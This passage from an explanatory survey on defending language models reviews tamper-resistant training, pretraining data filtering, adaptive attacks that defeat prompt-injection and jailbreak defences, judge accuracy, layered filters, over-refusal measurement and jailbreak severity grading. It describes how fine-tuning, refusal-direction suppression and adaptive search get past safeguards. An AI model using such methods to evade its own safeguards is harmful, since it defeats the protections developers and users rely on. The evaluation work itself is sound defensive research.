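None of these checks protects downloaded weights, so some researchers have tried to make the weights themselves hard to retrain. The best-known method is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. During training, the developer simulates a fine-tuning attack on the model, measures how harmful the attacked version is, and adjusts the original weights so that the attack achieves less. Roughly, the method minimises

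$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta).$$

The first term measures harm after the simulated attack, and the second keeps the model useful, with λ controlling how much the second term counts. This is adversarial training in which the attacker changes the model's weights instead of its prompts. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2025) reported that TAR withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps. Another method, SEAM, links harmful and ordinary skills so that harmful retraining damages the whole model.

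In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi et al. (2025) warned that tests of such defences can easily make them look more durable than they are. The largest comparison since then, *TamperBench* (2026), supports this warning. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. For each attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a knowledge test by no more than a tenth.

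Every model failed against at least one attack, scoring above 0.74 for harmfulness on the scale Murphy and colleagues used. TAR lowered one Llama model's worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but it cut the model's knowledge score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, were about as easy to retrain as small ones.

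Some defences helped against a weaker attacker. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps and mostly harmless data, a carefully tuned defence called Booster reduced one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, the score was at least 0.82 for every version of the two defences they tuned this way. Since anyone able to run 64 steps can probably run more, such defences protect mainly against accidents, which matter because harmless fine-tuning also weakened refusals in their tests.

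An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) suppressed the refusal direction instead. On one set of harmful requests, this raised attack success from 2% to 73% for a Llama model defended with SEAM and from 5% to 26% for one defended with TAR. They counted a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the attack worked. TAR's advantage over SEAM is uncertain because the paper reports two different failure rates for TAR on another set of requests, 33% in one place and 77% in another.

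Kuo and colleagues also trained models against this attack, which lowered its success by 10% to 20%. They attribute the weakness to harmful knowledge that the safeguards leave in the model.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A bookseller could use a model that was never trained on a mystery novel's last chapter, instead of training one to withhold the murderer's name. An attacker could retrain the model to stop refusing to name the murderer, but it still wouldn't have learned the name. The attacker would have to supply the missing chapter, which is harder than rewarding a model for revealing what it has already learned.

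O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology that has some bearing on weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering the pretraining data as follows:

1. Search each document for terms on a blocklist, and keep documents with fewer than two of them. This cleared more than 90% of documents cheaply.
2. Send the rest to a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, which separates worrying documents from ordinary biology.
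3. Remove the worrying ones and add other text to keep the amount of training the same.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the blocklist caught, about 8% of the total. Even the version with a classifier added less than 1% to the computing required. The filtered models scored near chance when they answered without a list of options to compare, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities.

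The filtered models remained resistant through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text removed from their training data. That is more than ten times as many steps as the best earlier defences withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breakers but did not affect the filtered models.

Ten thousand steps is still not much for a determined attacker, since the whole attack took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues think that getting good training data would be a greater obstacle, because the dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost over $200,000 to produce. Truly dangerous material should be harder to collect, though nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

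The filtered models could still use information in the prompt. When given a scientific abstract containing the answer, they did well on questions about it. Adding circuit breakers largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied passage. The model adds less for someone who already has the right passage and could read it, though it could still help a novice who can't understand it.

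Filtering training data also works better for removing facts than for removing behaviour. Other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a technical fact comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be abusive without any precise knowledge. A developer can't filter out the ability to write a threatening letter without removing much of what the model needs to write any letter.

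### Does filtering work on larger models?

The evidence from 2026 is encouraging but comes from small models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, removing either individual medical tokens or whole documents from the training data. With tokens removed, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the compute. Both effects grew with model size.

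Filtering also withstood retraining better than unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after pretraining. At the largest size, the model with filtered tokens needed 13 times as much medical text as the unlearned model to catch up with an unfiltered one. But larger models needed less text to recover relative to the compute used in pretraining, so filtering became easier to undo by that measure as models grew, though its advantage shrank more slowly than that of unlearning. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, so a developer can combine filtering with refusal training.

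Results from companies are less impressive. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), by Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that filtering reduced accuracy on a test of weapons-related knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filtered model kept two-thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The team did not test fine-tuning. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the data for its open gpt-oss models, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites work that found filtering ineffective in those models. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien, the lead researcher on the 6.9-billion-parameter models, wrote that OpenAI's negative results were hard to reconcile with the positive ones.

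Differences in the amount and quality of filtering, or in model size, could explain the disagreement. A more capable model may learn from the few documents that a filter misses, or infer the missing facts from harmless ones. *Open Technical Problems* treats both possibilities as unresolved. It also questions whether filtering can separate attack from defence in cybersecurity, where the same skills serve both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields than for narrow behaviours.

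Developers have been slow to adopt targeted filters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing personal data and explicit material from a new model's pretraining data, but leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to keep dangerous knowledge in a model without making it available to every user. The method steers what the model learns about a sensitive subject into a separate module, which the developer can switch off. A company could serve the same model with the module on for vetted biologists and off for the public, and could presumably delete the module before releasing the weights. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model, and warns that some knowledge may be too entangled with other knowledge for any method to separate.

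### Whether to release the weights

A developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so the last reliable control is the decision to release them. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI retrained it to be as capable as possible at hacking and, with web browsing, at harmful biology (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's threshold for high risk. On most biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well as the retrained model, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

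This test doesn't depend on refusals surviving retraining, and it lets the model look up what filtering removed. But the result supported releasing gpt-oss because the model was not capable enough to cross the threshold. If a stronger model crossed it, the result would be a reason to keep the weights private.

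## How to tell whether a fix has worked

OpenAI tested gpt-oss with the strongest attacks it could mount, including retraining the model. Most published tests of jailbreak fixes are weaker. Researchers usually replay a fixed list of known attacks and count how many still work.

Suppose the bookseller gathers 300 prompts that once made the assistant reveal an ending, retrains the model, runs the prompts again and gets no spoilers. A convincing test also has to show that the model hasn't just learned to recognise those prompts, and that it will still discuss detective novels.

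### Attackers who know the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested twelve defences, most of which had excellent published results. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to beat it and adapted it to that defence.

All their attacks repeat the same loop: propose an input, score the system's response, then keep and revise the promising inputs. In one version, a language model proposes the inputs and reinforcement learning updates its weights. Another uses a genetic algorithm, with a language model producing variations on the best attempts so far. The team tried gradient-based attacks on only one defence because it finds gradients unreliable for text. It also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

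| Kind | Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Over 95% |
| | RPO | Adds optimised defensive text to the prompt | 98% |
| Training | Circuit breakers | Disrupts activations on harmful text | 100% |
| | StruQ | Teaches the model to obey only the developer's slot | 100% |
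| | MetaSecAlign | Successor to SecAlign | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Over 90% |
| | PIGuard | Same | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden test task | Over 80% |
| | MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Against AgentDojo's built-in attacks, for example, the rate was as low as 1% for the first two prompting defences and 2% for MetaSecAlign. The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the attacker's chosen task, which was about as high as it was without a defence.

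Human competitors beat all 40 challenges. On a subset that the automated search also attempted, the search succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 100% for the people. This comparison somewhat favours the people because it pools their successes.

These results show that the defences can fail, but not how much effort a real attack would take. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power. The reinforcement-learning attacker had 32 sessions of five tries for each target, and the search against filters received the filter's confidence score, which an ordinary customer wouldn't get. A company that watches for repeated suspicious requests might stop such an attacker early, so a weak filter can still be worth having. The team agrees that filters block some unsophisticated attacks.

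### What the twelve defences leave out

Of the twelve defenses in the study, only RPO and circuit breakers target jailbreaks. The other ten target prompt injection, so the study is much stronger evidence about injection than about jailbreaks. Three of the four filters were small classifiers trained on known attacks, and Google keeps the design of the fourth, Model Armor, private. The team did not test account monitoring, rapid retraining after an attack, or classifiers like Anthropic's, which read the answer together with the prompt.

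They also left out designs such as CaMeL that limit what an agent can do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a fair test of these designs, in which the attacker knows the security policy, forges source labels where possible, and tries to talk the user into approving a harmful step. As of June 2026, according to the paper, it was unknown whether such defences would hold up better than the earlier ones.

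*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), by other researchers, retested seven of the twelve defences on a small Qwen model and confirmed the main finding that fixed attacks made defences look stronger than they were.

Some newer defences have done better against attackers who adapt. *AttriGuard* (2026) presents a defence that examines what caused each of an agent's tool calls. Giving attackers 500 tries instead of 200 noticeably improved attacks on older defences but not on this one. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that follows a prompt's activations through all of a model's layers. It caught 85% of adaptive attacks on one small model, while an older detector that relied on the refusal direction caught almost none. In both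 cases the defence's builders also designed the attack on it, so an outside team might still find a stronger one.

Nasr and colleagues draw a lesson for training from earlier work on image classifiers. Training on a fixed set of attacks failed quickly in that work. Only training that searched for new attacks as it went gave real robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. *DARWIN* (2026) applies this idea to a filter. The filter trained against an attacker that kept developing new strategies, and it caught 95.0% of unsafe text across nine benchmarks, compared with 89.6% for a filter trained on a fixed set of the same size. But an attacker with 150 strategies still succeeded 84% of the time against an earlier version of the filter, trained when the attacker had only 50, so a filter trained this way still needs regular retraining.

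### What zero successes can show

Even with a perfect choice of attacks, the bookseller's 300 failed prompts prove less than they seem to. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest value of *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

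For 300 tries, that gives about 1%. If each try has a 1% chance of success, a customer who makes 100 independent tries will get at least one spoiler with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The bookseller's perfect result is therefore compatible with a defence that usually fails against a customer who tries 100 times.

Suppose the bookseller wants 95% confidence that a customer has at most a 5% chance of success. The bookseller then needs about 58 times as many failed tries as the customer will have, or roughly 5,800 for a customer with 100 tries.

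Small tests leave much more room for doubt. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports that none of 12 adaptive attempts got a system to authorise a forbidden action. On those attempts alone, the attacks' true success rate could be as high as 22%. The paper also offers a proof that the system's boundary holds, which is far better evidence than the 12 attempts.

A single success, as in Kuszmar's retest of Inception, shows only that the rate isn't zero.

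The bound assumes that tries are independent, but tries at the same request tend to succeed or fail together. The bookseller therefore learns less from ten tries at each of 30 requests than from one try at each of 300. The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. MetaSecAlign's 2% probably measured its resistance to AgentDojo's fixed attacks accurately, but a larger sample of the same attacks would not have predicted the 96%.

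### Who decides what counts as a success

Few teams can afford to have people read thousands of answers, so most use an automated judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges on two sets of answers that people had labelled. The first set has 400 answers from four models, including refusals. The second has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, 73 of them labelled as successful jailbreaks, and is harder to judge because the refusals were removed.

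The judges define success differently. HarmBench is a classifier trained to recognise harmful behaviour, while JailbreakBench asks a language model for one overall verdict. StrongReject first checks for a refusal, then scores how specific and convincing the answer is. JADES breaks the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. Mu used the same language model for every judge that needed one, so that differences would come from the method. Three of the six show the range:

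| Judge | Agreement with people, first set | Agreement, second set |
|---|---|---|
| JADES | 92.3% | 95.2% |
| StrongReject | 89.5% | 93.0% |
| JailbreakBench | – | 85.5% |

JADES came first on both sets. Its developers had created the first set, which might have favoured it, but another team created the second.

Overall agreement with human labels can hide many errors. Mu's figures imply that JailbreakBench labelled about 85 answers in the second set as successes and was wrong about 30 of them. It also missed about 18 real successes. Many of these errors cancelled out, so it would report an attack success rate of 26%, close to the 22% that people found. But anyone who studied the answers it labelled as successes to learn how the attacks worked would be misled by more than a third of them.

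The effect on a fix depends on how rare real successes are. If *r* is the true attack success rate, *s* the share of real successes that the judge catches and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then

$$\text{measured rate}=r\,s+(1-r)\,f.$$

Suppose the judge flags 90% of harmful answers (*s*) and 6% of harmless ones (*f*). A fix that lowers the true rate of harmful answers from 50% to 1% lowers the measured rate only from 48% to about 7%. The true rate falls fiftyfold, but the measured rate falls only about sevenfold. A judge that misses harmful answers makes a bad fix look good.

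The judge's accuracy can also change when the defence does. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) reports a smaller check in which HarmBench's judge agreed with people on 82% of answers from undefended models and 90% of answers from defended ones. A difference in rates before and after a fix can therefore include a change in the judge's accuracy. An adaptive attack that searches for high scores may also find harmless answers that the judge wrongly marks as harmful. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to rule this out.

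### Combining filters

Luo and Han designed CASCADE to find out which defences work well together. They started with 19 attacks and 15 defences at three stages: filters on the prompt, changes to the prompt, and filters on the answer.

1. They tried the attacks on six undefended models and kept five effective ones of different kinds.
2. They discarded defences that made models' ordinary answers much worse.
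3. They tested the remaining defences against the five attacks on two old models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, which are easy to jailbreak.
4. They combined the best defences from different stages and tested the combinations, including on newer models.

Each attack had 5 to 80 tries per request, depending on its type, and a request counted as jailbroken if any try worked. The table gives the average percentage by which each recommended combination reduced the success of the five attacks. For GPT-5.4-mini, it also shows the change in a score for ordinary usefulness and the share of 250 harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts that the system rejected.

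| Combination | Cut in attack success, old models | Cut, GPT-5.4-mini | Usefulness, GPT-5.4-mini | Harmless prompts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two input filters, a safety reminder and three output filters | 97.4% | 100% | +1.4% | 7.6% |
| Two input filters and two output filters | 94.6% | 92.3% | −1.9% | 8.0% |
| Two input filters | 86.7% | 90.4% | −6.3% | 1.2% |

Filters accounted for most of the reduction in attack success. On the old models, the safety reminder alone reduced attack success by only 18%, and RPO, which Nasr and colleagues also defeated, reduced it by 2%. The largest combination of defenses added about two seconds to each answer on the researchers' hardware, while the two input filters alone added no measurable delay.

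Filters at different stages helped most when they missed different attacks. In one attack, a language model rewrites the request in nested form. On Vicuna, this attack succeeded on 48% of requests against two input filters, 11% against two output filters and 4% against all four. Another attack, which hides the request in a series of other tasks, succeeded on 19% of requests against the input filters, 56% against the output filters and 20% against all four, so the output filters added nothing. If each new layer multiplied the protection, the rate against all four would have been about half that. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) studies this overlap with attackers who know the defences, a harder test than Luo and Han used.

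CASCADE gives only indirect evidence about training, because Luo and Han did not retrain any model. They found that well-known persona prompts worked on nearly every request to Vicuna but almost never on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, and they credit modern safety training. An attack that hides a request among other tasks worked on 98% of requests to GPT-4o but only 7.5% to GPT-5.4-mini, while the success rate of an attack with an optimised suffix rose from 9% to 74%. These comparisons are rough because the two models were tested on different sets of requests, but the newer model was clearly not safer against every attack. The largest combination of filters stopped all five attacks on GPT-5.4-mini, including the suffix attack, which the model's own training mostly failed to stop.

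The averages count each attack equally, so stopping one that worked on 2% of requests to GPT-5.4-mini adds as much to the average as stopping the one that worked on 74%. More importantly, Luo and Han chose their attacks on undefended models, and they acknowledge that this may have missed attacks aimed at particular defences. All three recommended combinations include a version of PromptGuard, which Nasr and colleagues got past more than 90% of the time. CASCADE is a useful guide to stopping people who copy known jailbreaks, but its figures probably overstate how well the defences would stop someone who studies the filters first.

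### The matching test for over-refusal

An assistant can pass any attack test by refusing everything, so each measurement of attack success needs a measurement of over-refusal on the same version of the system with the same settings.

A test of a fix should measure how often the model refuses harmless prompts, because an ordinary usefulness score can miss this. In CASCADE, the largest combination of defenses slightly raised GPT-5.4-mini's usefulness score but rejected 7.6% of the harmless sensitive-sounding prompts. The two input filters lowered usefulness most but rejected only 1.2% of those prompts. Ranking the combinations by usefulness score alone gives almost the opposite order from ranking them by over-refusal. Luo and Han argue that the rejections came from extreme cases, such as a question about a fictional character's credit card details, and matter little to most users. They would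 matter a great deal to a bookseller whose customers regularly ask about fictional crimes.

The harmless prompts should therefore resemble the harmful ones. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues give the example of a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake. Developers often set a detector's alarm threshold using everyday prompts, and a threshold that gives false alarms on 5% of those may give far more on questions like this. The detector built by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues caught 95% of jailbreaks of one Llama model, with false alarms on 5% of ordinary prompts and only 2% of the sensitive-sounding ones.

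For the bookseller, a fair test might include, for each attempt to get a novel's ending, an innocent question about the same novel. The same statistical limits apply to harmless prompts. Without filters, GPT-5.4-mini rejected none of the 250 harmless prompts, but its true rejection rate on such prompts could still be about 1.2%.

### How long an expert needs

Attack success rates become less informative as defences improve, because a skilled attacker with enough time often still reaches a high rate. The time needed to find a working attack can still show progress. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. The institute's experts tested both for universal jailbreaks that would get the model to help with biological misuse. They found one in 10 minutes for the earlier model, using a weakness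 that was already public, but needed more than seven hours and a new technique for the later model.

This roughly fortyfold increase is real progress, and the UK AI Security Institute links such gains to extra layers of protection, including safety training like deliberative alignment and monitoring like Anthropic's classifiers. But the experts still found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. They also expected a novice to need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

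Progress was very uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a summary of the institute's work, gives about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Better general abilities didn't seem to help much. Across models attacked in a public competition, scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

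In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which could reduce the expert time needed to find them. According to The Decoder, the institute later took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to comply with malicious cyber requests. The earlier seven-hour result concerned biology, so the two times don't show a trend. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

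*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures cost in money instead. In July it compared what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in the test, which found no universal jailbreak of either for less than an estimated $14,000. The UK institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 before its launch, some of them within hours. Both results can hold because experts who invent new attacks can succeed where a given set of attacks fails. The reliability of a minimum cost therefore depends on how thoroughly testers searched for attacks.

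### Grading what gets through

A jailbreak found in ten minutes may do far more harm than one that took seven hours to find. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale to help companies and governments describe how serious a jailbreak is when it is used for cyberattacks. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level should be several times more serious than the one below.

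Reviewers add up scores on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or tasks it works on. A jailbreak that exposes only one software flaw scores zero here.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work can score zero.

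If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower.

They can raise it when no near-term mitigation exists because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability that will take a long time to patch. Attackers can keep using such a jailbreak after its discovery. They can also raise it if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with other unfixed ones.

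The capability score depends on what other tools are available at the time. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before the flaw was public, that would have been severe. Scanners now detect it, so the same output would be CJS-0. A jailbreak's level can therefore fall because other tools have improved, even if the developer never fixes it.

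This also limits the provision for jailbreaks that are hard to fix. The "fix this code" technique is hard to block completely, but much weaker models could produce the same results. Its capability gain is therefore zero, and it would be rated CJS-0 however long a complete fix took.
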